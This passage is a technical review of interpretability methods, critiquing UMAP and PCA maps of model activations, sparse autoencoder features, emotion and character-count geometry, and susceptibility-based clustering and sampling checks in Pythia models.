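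The data may have no separate groups. In an earlier layer, HDBSCAN run without UMAP put 38,373 of the 40,000 signals into one group. A two-dimensional UMAP plot of that layer showed a continuous path along which the signal-to-noise ratio changed gradually. A continuous path is plausible because conventional receivers also adjust gradually to noise. The number of branches is less certain because the newer way of summarizing the activations gave two paths that met where the signal was weakest.

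These results don't contradict those of Herrmann and colleagues, who found known groups more easily after applying UMAP. Their datasets had groups to find.

Tuononen and colleagues also trained separate networks to predict two other signal properties from DeepRx's activations, without using a map. These were the delay spread, which describes how far apart in time a signal's echoes arrive, and the speed of the user's device. Both attempts failed, and the predictions for delay spread stayed near the average. The maps showed no visible pattern for delay spread either. A physical reason is that the simulated bandwidth can only distinguish echoes at least 174 nanoseconds apart, and the delay spreads ranged from 10 to 300 nanoseconds. In a map of one layer, slower devices seemed to lie near the middle, but the map was noisy and the prediction of speed had failed in the layers they tested, so this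 pattern needs stronger evidence.

### Neighbourhoods of learned features

Training a sparse autoencoder penalizes both the error in rebuilding each activation vector and the number of directions used. A map of its features has one point for each direction.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) report in *The Geometry of Concepts* that related features were close together in the UMAP map of these features, and in a map from a larger model the following year. Earlier work on toy models had suggested instead that feature directions would be spread out, almost at right angles to one another.

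*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied UMAP to the feature directions in dictionaries from two models of single-cell biology and obtained structureless clouds. It attributes this to the directions being almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0007 between pairs. But a low average is weak evidence that the features don't cluster. Suppose 4,000 features form 400 tight groups of ten, with a similarity of 0.8 within groups and 0 between them. Only 0.2% of pairs are in the same group, so the average similarity is about 0.002. Each feature's similarity to its nearest neighbours would be more informative.

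Li and colleagues tested the neighbourhoods with information that the directions do not contain. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, and recorded which of about 16,000 features were active in each block of 256 tokens. For every pair of features they computed the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If each of two features is active in 100 of 1,000 blocks, and both are active in 60, then

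φ = (60 × 860 − 40 × 40) / (100 × 900) = 0.56

where 860 is the number of blocks with neither feature and each 40 is the number with only one of them.

They clustered the features by these coefficients, without using the directions. With two clusters, the features in one were active mostly on code and mathematics, and those in the other mostly on English text. A t-SNE plot of the directions, coloured by cluster, showed the two clusters in different regions.

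They clustered the features a second time, by the angles between their directions, and measured how well the two clusterings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's co-activity cluster from its direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random directions. Neither test uses the t-SNE coordinates, so the plot only illustrates the result.

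Such large figures rule out chance, but they do not show that the relation is strong, because with 16,000 features even a weak relation is far from chance. Some agreement is also expected because two features with similar directions are likely to respond to the same activation vectors, and so to be active in the same blocks. Counting only cases where the two features are active on different tokens would remove much of this effect.

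Li and colleagues also examined the overall shape of the cloud of directions. In layer 12, the variance of the nth component falls roughly as n^(−0.47). If this held exactly for the 100 components they kept, PC1 would explain about 5% of the variance, and the cloud would be only three times as wide along PC1 as along PC100. There is therefore no reason to expect a map of these features to be elongated along PC1, and a line drawn along PC1 would explain little of the map's layout.

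They also compared the cloud's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, with that of a Gaussian with the same covariance. Maps usually lack this kind of null comparison, but the result is hard to use because it contradicts their definition. They define a larger gap between the two entropies as stronger clustering, yet report the strongest clustering in the middle layers, where the gap is smallest. The printed formula for the Gaussian's entropy also lacks a factor of ½. Applying the same estimator to artificial Gaussian samples would give a clearer answer.

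They also found that principal components can be misleading. They looked for word relations such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", which should appear as parallelograms among the activation vectors. In the earliest layer, PC1 of the differences between word vectors mainly reflected word length. Removing such directions made the parallelograms much clearer, but they used linear discriminant analysis, which favours that outcome because it chooses directions that separate labelled groups. A PC1 line through a map of those differences would have followed word length, even if it fitted the map well.

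*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, uses UMAP maps of feature directions only for exploration. It also proposes comparing maps of models trained on different data, which is riskier, as Chari and Pachter showed with two maps of pancreas cells.

A patch of neighbouring features can also mislead when the model represents something continuous. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders break continuous shapes into many local, partly redundant features, which could look like a family of separate concepts on a map.

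### A map of emotions

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how energetic they are). *Meandering on Manifolds*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, shows a UMAP plot of six emotions from Llama 3.1 8B beside a plot of human ratings on these two scales, and the arrangements look alike.

The points come from the model's answers, although the post describes them as activation centroids. In the underlying paper, *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave the model short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate the story's happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust from 0 to 10, so each point began as six scores. They fitted UMAP to the 1,000 sentences with the highest score for each emotion. Choosing these extreme examples partly explains the map's distinct corners. They made a separate map from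 the activations.

They then averaged the map positions for each emotion and measured the distances between the six averages. These distances had a correlation of 0.93 with the distances between human ratings. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because six emotions give only fifteen distances and moving one emotion changes five of them. The six labels can be arranged in 720 ways, so a test that shuffles them could not produce a p-value below about 0.0014. The published p-value is below 0.001, so it presumably comes from a test that treats the distances as independent.

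The comparison also depends on distances in a UMAP plot, which are unreliable. Bigelow and colleagues could have measured distances between the original six-number vectors instead.

The distances between emotions in the map of scores had a correlation of 0.92 with those in the map of activations. For a control set of six largely unrelated concepts, including animals and magic, the correlation was still 0.71. Much of the agreement between the two maps can therefore arise even when the concepts don't form a meaningful set.

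Other studies support the valence and arousal pattern without using UMAP. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used multidimensional scaling and compared the result at each layer with human ratings. They shuffled the emotion labels to estimate how much agreement would occur by chance. The agreement was statistically significant in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B.

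Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used regressions to predict valence and arousal from the internal vectors of models including Llama 3.1 8B. The predictions correlated with the target scores at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. Those scores came from the models' own ratings, so the correlations are evidence that a model's internals are consistent with its answers, but they don't measure agreement with people.

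Bigelow and colleagues also predicted the emotion scores directly from the activations, using a linear probe, which is a linear regression on the activation vector. Its typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers took these activations while the model processed only the story, before any question about emotion. The probe's accuracy is better evidence than the map that the activations contain information about emotion.

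They then added emotion directions to the activations, a technique called steering. Steering towards sadness also raised the model's ratings of anger and lowered its ratings of happiness. Across pairs of emotions, these side effects correlated at 0.65 with the arrangement in the map, while the arrangement of the unrelated concepts did not predict them. These results give the emotion map some support that its resemblance to human ratings cannot, because they link the arrangement to changes in the model's behaviour. But steering acted on directions in the original space, so it does not show that the model uses the curve in the UMAP plot.

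### A curve of character counts

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used PCA instead of UMAP to study a continuous shape. They wanted to know how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so it has to track the number of characters in the current line.

For each position in a line from 1 to 150, researchers averaged the layer-2 activations of all tokens at that position. The first six principal components explained 95% of the variance in these averages. In the first three components, the averages form a helix-like curve ordered by position. Ten features from a sparse dictionary (a relative of the sparse autoencoder) divide the curve into overlapping stretches. An analyst who saw only those features might have taken them for ten categories of position.

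A linear probe could predict the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the model does not store the count along one straight direction. A successful probe shows that information is present, but does not show the shape in which the model stores it.

The curve also has ripples. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in the angles between the features' directions and between the probes' directions, so the ripples are not just an effect of drawing the curve in three dimensions. This check matters because PCA can make smooth data look like waves, as in Shinn's examples. Gurnee and colleagues explain the ripples as a result of packing many distinguishable counts into few dimensions. Nearby counts have similar vectors, more distant ones point in partly opposite directions, and still more distant ones become slightly similar again.

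To test whether the model relies on this part of the activations, they removed the subspace that contains the curve and, for comparison, a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Removing the curve's subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break.

A second intervention changed the count itself. The researchers used a prompt that ended 42 characters into a line. To imitate a count of 60, for example, they subtracted the average vector for 42 and added the average vector for 60. They made matching changes at the last two tokens in three early layers and repeated this for many counts. The model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly, even when they altered only the six dimensions of the PCA plot. This is much stronger evidence than the shape of the curve, because it shows that moving along the curve changes the model's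 prediction.

The geometry also helped explain the next step of the computation. Some attention heads rotate the curve of character counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. When the two match, the head attends to the previous line break, a signal that the line is nearly full. The heads compare vectors by their dot products, which depend on angles and lengths in the original space. UMAP preserves neither, though it would probably draw the 150 averages along a curve in the right order.

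## Tests that do not depend on the picture

Gurnee and colleagues were looking for a count of characters, so they could test for it directly. An analyst with no hypothesis can still avoid relying on a map by having a program search for groups among the original vectors. Gordon and colleagues did this with susceptibility vectors from Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. Their table has 780,000 rows (60,000 tokens from each of thirteen text collections) and 32 columns, one per model component. They also drew UMAP maps, but call their role "purely illustrative".

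### From the table to a graph

They first standardize the columns and then subtract each row's mean from it, so that tokens count as similar if their responses are relatively high in the same heads, however strong the overall response. Suppose three tokens have standardized responses of (1, 1.2, 0.8), (3, 3.2, 2.8) and (1, 0.8, 1.2) in three heads. The first token is 0.57 units from the third and 3.46 from the second. After the row means are subtracted, the first two tokens are both (0, 0.2, −0.2), and the third is still 0.57 away.

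Gordon and colleagues equate row-centring with removing PC1, which explains 71% of the variance in their table. The two are exactly equivalent only if PC1 weights every column equally. If the standard deviation of its weights were a third of their mean, row-centring would leave a tenth of PC1's variance, which would be about a fifth of the remaining variance in the table. Even so, row-centring removes most of the variance along the direction that stretches a map into a long body, so the clusters are unlikely to be just slices of that body.

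Next they link each token to its 45 nearest neighbours. A link between points x and y at distance d has the weight

w = exp( −d² / (σₓ·σᵧ) )

where σₓ is the distance from x to its 45th neighbour, and σᵧ is the same for y. As in UMAP, making all the distances ten times longer changes nothing. But there is no offset to guarantee each point a full-strength link. If an outlier is 10 units from a body whose points have a σ of 1, its own σ is about 10, and its links have a weight of about exp(−10), or 0.00005. UMAP would tie the same outlier to the body with a link of weight 1.

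The maps in the paper come from the standardized table without row-centring, so they use a different neighbour graph from the one used to find the clusters. A cluster that looks scattered in the map may still be compact in the space where the program found it.

### Conductance on a small graph

Conductance measures how well a set of points is separated from the rest of the graph. If the degree of a point is the total weight of its links, then the conductance of a set S is

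(weight of the links that leave S) / (sum of the degrees in S)

or, if the points outside S have the smaller sum of degrees, the same weight divided by that sum.

In a small example, six points form two triangles, ABC and DEF. Each side is a link of weight 1, and a weak link of weight 0.2 joins C to D. The degrees are 2 for A, B, E and F, and 2.2 for C and D. Only the weak link leaves the set {A, B, C}, whose degrees sum to 6.2, so its conductance is 0.2/6.2 ≈ 0.03. Two full links leave {A, B}, whose degrees sum to 4, so its conductance is 2/4 = 0.5. The conductance of {A, D} is 1, because A and D are not linked to each other and all their links leave the set.

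A program cannot try every subset of 780,000 points, so Gordon and colleagues use an existing method based on personalized PageRank. An imaginary walker starts at a chosen point, the seed, and follows links at random, with heavier links more likely. At each step, the walker has a fixed chance of jumping back to the seed. A point's rank is the share of time the walker spends there. The program sorts the points by rank and computes the conductance of the set containing the first point, then the first two, and so on.

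With A as the seed and a 20% chance of returning, the small graph gives these results:

| Point added | Its rank | Conductance of the set so far |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 |
| C | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.02 | 1 |

The third row has the lowest value, so the program outputs the triangle A, B, C. In the real graph, the walker has a 0.1% chance of returning at each step, so it takes about a thousand steps between returns, and the calculation reaches roughly 10,000 points around each seed.

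At first, most seeds fall in the dense main body, where the best set is nearly everything the walker can reach. If the best set contains over 99% of the points with a positive rank, the program discards them all as possible seeds. If it has fewer than 20 points, the program treats the seed as isolated. Any other set counts as a cluster, whatever its conductance, and its members cannot be used as seeds later. The search ends when fewer than 0.1% of the points are left to try.

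### What the clusters contain

The search found 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens each, so they cover at most 64% of the table. One cluster contains 7,071 prepositions, and another contains 60 dashes.

The same token can appear in different clusters depending on its use. Asterisks that mean multiplication are in different clusters from asterisks that mark italics, and opening quotation marks are separate from closing ones. Some clusters also contain different tokens, such as the letters h, u, y, o and w when they are variable names after a multiplication sign. Both patterns are evidence that the vectors reflect context as well as token identity.

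A language model wrote the cluster labels, and the researchers reviewed them. They also read 30 randomly chosen clusters more closely and judged that in most of them, over 90% of the examples fitted a single theme. People can find a theme in many collections of short text, so a blind comparison would be stronger. For example, the reviewers could also judge sets of tokens matched for spelling but drawn from several clusters.

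The choice of texts matters here as it did in the maps. Many clusters come from one of the thirteen collections, a set of mathematics questions that a program generated from templates. These clusters include "True" and "False" as answers and "Let" at the start of a problem. Tokens in near-identical contexts will have near-identical vectors whether or not the model has a special mechanism for them.

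Gordon and colleagues offer a theory of why clusters form. They break the statistics of the text into "modes", which are patterns linking kinds of context to kinds of continuation. Suppose three contexts all end in a full stop. A capitalized word always follows the first, a line break always follows the second, and the two are equally likely after the third. A singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, gives one mode for the average of the two continuations and another for the contrast between them. The third context has no weight on the contrast mode.

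A token's susceptibility vector is, apart from a constant, a sum of the model's responses to the modes, each weighted by how strongly that mode accounts for the token. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar vectors. But tokens can also have similar vectors because the model is insensitive to whatever distinguishes them. A cluster could mean either that the model has learned a pattern or that it has failed to learn a distinction. We can't yet tell which from the theory, because computing the real modes would require the full distribution of the text.

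### Comparison with learned features and larger models

As an outside check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. No autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so they used some that other researchers had trained on Pythia-70M, a model five times as large. They took up to 30 examples from each cluster. A feature counted as active on an example if its value at the target token was at least 0.1 and in the top tenth of its values in the surrounding 60 tokens. A leading feature matched the cluster if it was active on at least 80% of the examples.

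By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) have a matching feature. Chance cannot explain this, because a feature that passed on a random tenth of tokens would have a probability of about 3 in 10^19 of passing on 24 or more of 30. The comparison is also independent of the neighbour graph, since the features come from activations, which the susceptibility calculation never clusters.

One matched feature is active on 93.3% of the examples in a cluster of opening parentheses after function names, and on 4.3% of examples from other clusters. A feature that responds to every opening parenthesis could produce similar results, because the other clusters were selected at random and few of them would consist of parentheses. Testing the feature on the cluster of parentheses that introduce list items would show whether it distinguishes parentheses by function or only detects the token.

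The researchers also computed susceptibilities for the same tokens in five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They built a new graph for each model and measured the conductance of the original 510 clusters in it. The clusters had conductance well below 1 in every model, while random sets of points had conductance close to 1.

Random sets are an easy standard to beat. A random 1,000 of the 780,000 tokens will include only about 0.13% of each member's neighbours, so its conductance will be about 0.999. Any set of tokens with something in common, such as all the commas, would probably score lower. A fairer comparison would use random sets with the same mix of tokens as each cluster. Still, the clusters are not specific to one small network, though they may reflect patterns in the text, since all the Pythia models learned from the same data with the same tokenizer.

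When the researchers ran a new search on the larger models, they found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. They suggest that sampling is harder in larger models, that distances are noisier with more columns (410 for the two largest), and that larger models respond to more patterns at once.

### The Gaussian-noise control

The random weight changes used to compute a susceptibility normally favour a low loss. In a control experiment, Gordon and colleagues removed that preference, leaving only Gaussian noise around the trained weights, and repeated the analysis on Pythia-14M.

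| | Usual sampling | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |
| Most of the table the clusters could cover | 64% | 21% |
| Variance explained by PC1 | 71% | 87% |

The columns are more alike with Gaussian noise. If all pairs of columns were equally correlated, these shares of variance would correspond to a correlation of 0.70 with the usual sampling and 0.87 with the noise. The separation between opening and closing quotation marks also disappeared with the noise. Gordon and colleagues conclude that much of the detail comes from the shape of the loss around the trained weights, and the quotation-mark result is good evidence for that. The number of clusters is weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, there is no clear measure of cluster quality.

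The control, which used noise unrelated to the loss, still produced 288 clusters, so much of the grouping does not depend on the refined sampling.

Both tables in this control come from the same trained network and the same text, so comparing them does not show how many clusters the program would find in data that have none. Running the program on a null dataset would test this. The dataset could be artificial rows with the covariance of the real table, or the real table with its component scores shuffled. This would take little compute compared with the original experiment, which used between 16 and 40 GPUs for up to five days per model.

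### Errors that remain in the graph

Clustering in the original space removes layout error. If UMAP tears a continuous body in two, the links across the tear are still in the graph, so the tear does not lower either half's conductance. Graph error remains, because this method, like UMAP, starts by listing each point's nearest neighbours. If noise creates false links or thin sampling leaves a false gap, the clusters will contain the same error.

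The choice of k also matters here. With 45 neighbours per token, the members of a small group must link to points outside it, although those links are weak if the outside points are much farther away. Gordon and colleagues report that their results hold under reasonable changes in the settings, though cluster boundaries can move.

Chau and colleagues analyse UMAP's own graph instead of building another one. They tested three standard measures on two sets of 60,000 images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

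The ordinary form of PageRank has no seed. A point ranks highly if many points list it as a neighbour, especially if those points rank highly themselves. When the researchers varied k from 5 to 100, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.95 for the digits and 0.94 for the clothing. The top-ranked images looked like typical examples of their class, and the bottom-ranked ones looked odd.

The second measure, coreness, comes from repeatedly removing the points that appear in the fewest of the remaining points' neighbour lists. The points removed last are in the densest parts of the graph. By this measure, 3% of the digits were peripheral, compared with 18% of the clothing, and the innermost core of the digits contained only 1s.

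The third is the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a point's neighbours that are linked to each other. The 6s form one solid mass in the map, but selecting those with high coefficients revealed small groups with the same slant or loop. For the 5% of digits with the highest coefficients, 98% of neighbours were the same digit, compared with 90% for digits chosen at random.

These measures could reveal outliers in model internals, which UMAP tends to hide inside clusters. An outlier that is not among any other point's neighbours will have the lowest coreness, wherever the map puts it. An analyst could colour the map by coreness before interpreting an odd token in the middle of a cluster. Each of the three measures took less than a second on the digits.

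PageRank scores call for more caution in many dimensions, where Bergam and colleagues found that a central point can be the nearest neighbour of all the others. Such a point would rank near the top, so the "most representative" token of a group may just be the most average one. A result that is stable across k could still come from uneven sampling.

### Changing the training data

Graphs and clusters describe the vectors of a finished model, but an experiment that changes the model can test what produced them. Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities to decide how to change the training data, an approach they call patterning.

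If dh is a list of small changes in the weight that each token gets in the data, χ the table of susceptibilities (with a row per component here) and dμ the resulting changes in the components, then

dμ = χ·dh

Patterning solves this equation in reverse, using the desired change in the components to find the necessary change in the data. Suppose that adding one unit of weight to token A moves the first head by 2 and the second by 1, and adding one unit to token B moves them by 1 and 2. To move the first head up by 1 and the second down by 1, the changes in weight a and b must satisfy 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = −1, so a = 1 and b = −1. Moving both heads up by 1 takes only a third of a unit for each token. Moving the heads in opposite directions takes a larger change because the tokens mostly push them the same way. In the susceptibility table of Wang and colleagues, the spread along PC2 is about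 a sixth of the spread along PC1, so moving the heads along PC2 would take roughly six times as large a change in the data as moving them the same distance along PC1.

The retraining experiment in the case study applies this to PC2 of the 3-million-parameter model. The published scheme weighted tokens by their PC2 score, which was gentler and affected more tokens than deleting induction tokens would have. In the most extreme version, tokens scoring below −2 had no weight, tokens scoring above 0 kept full weight, and the weight rose linearly in between. A token at −0.6, about one standard deviation below zero, kept 70% of its weight. Every token with a negative score therefore counted for less, which may be why the model's responses to numbers and parts of words also changed.

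In that version, the heads' susceptibilities to induction patterns were about a tenth of normal, and both the induction heads and the previous-token heads in the first layer formed poorly.

The experiment only partly supports calling PC2 "the induction circuit". A principal component pairs a direction among tokens with a direction among heads. For the token direction, the experiment supports the claim that tokens at the negative end of PC2 are ones the induction heads learn from. But we would expect much the same result from removing repeated phrases even without PCA, because induction heads continue repeated phrases. Supporting the head direction would take evidence that changing the data along PC2 changes the heads in proportion to PC2's weights. Wang and Murfet describe PC2 more cautiously, as pairing a balance between the circuit and the rest of the model with a difference between word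 endings and induction patterns.

The four weightings also do not include a useful control. Shuffling the weights among the tokens, or choosing tokens by their PC3 scores, would show how much any disturbance of this size impairs induction heads. The omission is understandable, since computing the susceptibilities for the experiment took about 500 times as much compute as training the model once.

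In their second experiment, which uses neither principal components nor a map, small transformers learned to judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data contained no strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in a wrong order, such as ")(", so a model could fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts. Testing a model on the missing strings shows which rule it learned, because only the nesting rule rejects them.

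Here the susceptibilities concern the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the data constrain a model's weights. According to the theory, when two solutions fit equally well, training favours the one with the lower coefficient. Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise the coefficient of one solution more than the other. One kind was a correctly nested string followed by two extra closing parentheses, and they predicted that adding many of these would push models towards counting.

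They trained 100 models on each version of the data. With the original data, the average accuracy on the missing strings was 0.310, reflecting a mixture of both rules. With the extra "almost nested" strings, it was 0.004, and all 100 models counted. Strings with almost equal counts, meant to have the opposite effect, raised the average to 0.497, but not for the intended reason. They should have raised the coefficient of the counting solution, but instead they lowered the coefficients of both solutions, and lowered that of the nesting solution more.

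Susceptibilities succeeded here as a guide to training, although the explanation partly failed. The result does not directly support reading a principal component as a circuit, because the researchers compared two known solutions and never had to interpret a component.

### Whether the vectors are measured well

All of these methods, including the map, use the numbers in the table without checking them. But a susceptibility describes the trained model only if the model still behaves much the same after random changes to its weights. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) checked how far these changes go in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*.

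They estimated local learning coefficients on a bracket-completion task using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, the sampling method behind the susceptibility maps. They first defined a region in which the model's predictions are nearly intact, then ran pairs of sampling chains under 24 conditions, covering five single components and the full model, each at four stages of training. The table gives medians for the movement of the weights, relative to the typical size of a weight, and the full model's loss on closing brackets at the end of training. Without any changes, that loss is 1.38.

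| Settings | Movement of the weights | Chains that ended inside the region | Loss of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, small steps | 3.0 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard, larger steps | 6.9 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Settings of their own main sweep | 4.8 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Very strong pull back to the trained weights | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

Both standard rows use the lower of the two loss weights that Ji and colleagues tried. Guessing uniformly among the 50,304 vocabulary tokens would give a loss of 10.83, so the model in the third row had lost almost all of its ability. In the first row the loss fell below its original value because the chain had in effect trained the model on the test batch. A pull strong enough to keep the weights close overwhelms the loss, and the samples are then just Gaussian noise. Ji and colleagues conclude that tuning the sampler cannot solve the problem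 and that one has to restrict the samples to the region directly.

They did not test susceptibilities, so the result carries over only in part. Gordon and colleagues used a preconditioned sampler, which adapts its step size for each weight, and their main results concern a much smaller model. But for every model up to 1.4 billion parameters, they set the pull to 300, as in the case study. That pull by itself would let each weight vary by about 0.06, while a typical weight in Pythia-1B is about 0.024, based on figures from Ji and colleagues. A pull of 300 could therefore let weights in a model of that scale move by more than twice their typical size, though the loss and the adaptive steps could make the real movement smaller or larger. The concern is most serious for the claim that clusters persist in the largest models.

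In the 3-million-parameter model, the noise would reach its full spread within a few dozen steps. Whether 0.06 is a large movement there depends on the size of that model's trained weights.

If the samples do move too far from the trained weights, a susceptibility is still a well-defined covariance, but it describes a damaged network. Two tokens might then be neighbours because their losses rise together as the model breaks down, rather than because the trained model handles them alike. This effect would tend to group tokens that are identical or equally common, and some of the published clusters are groups of this kind.

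Several results are evidence against complete failure. PC2 picked out the induction circuit that other methods had already found. Opening and closing quotation marks separated under the usual sampling but not under Gaussian noise. Even in Pythia-1B, where the samples wandered, the learning coefficients estimated from them correlated with the model's ability to track the last unclosed bracket (0.46 after controlling for loss, training step and weight size), while none of the strictly local measurements did.

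Two checks that need little computation would make a susceptibility table easier to trust. First, the researchers could publish the loss of the sampled models beside that of the trained model, along with how far the weights moved relative to their size. Second, they could build the neighbour graph twice, from separate halves of the samples, and count how many of each token's 45 neighbours appear in both graphs. A low count would mean that random error determines which tokens are linked. But the count could be high even if all the samples had moved too far from the trained model. Both halves would share that fault, so only the first check would detect it.
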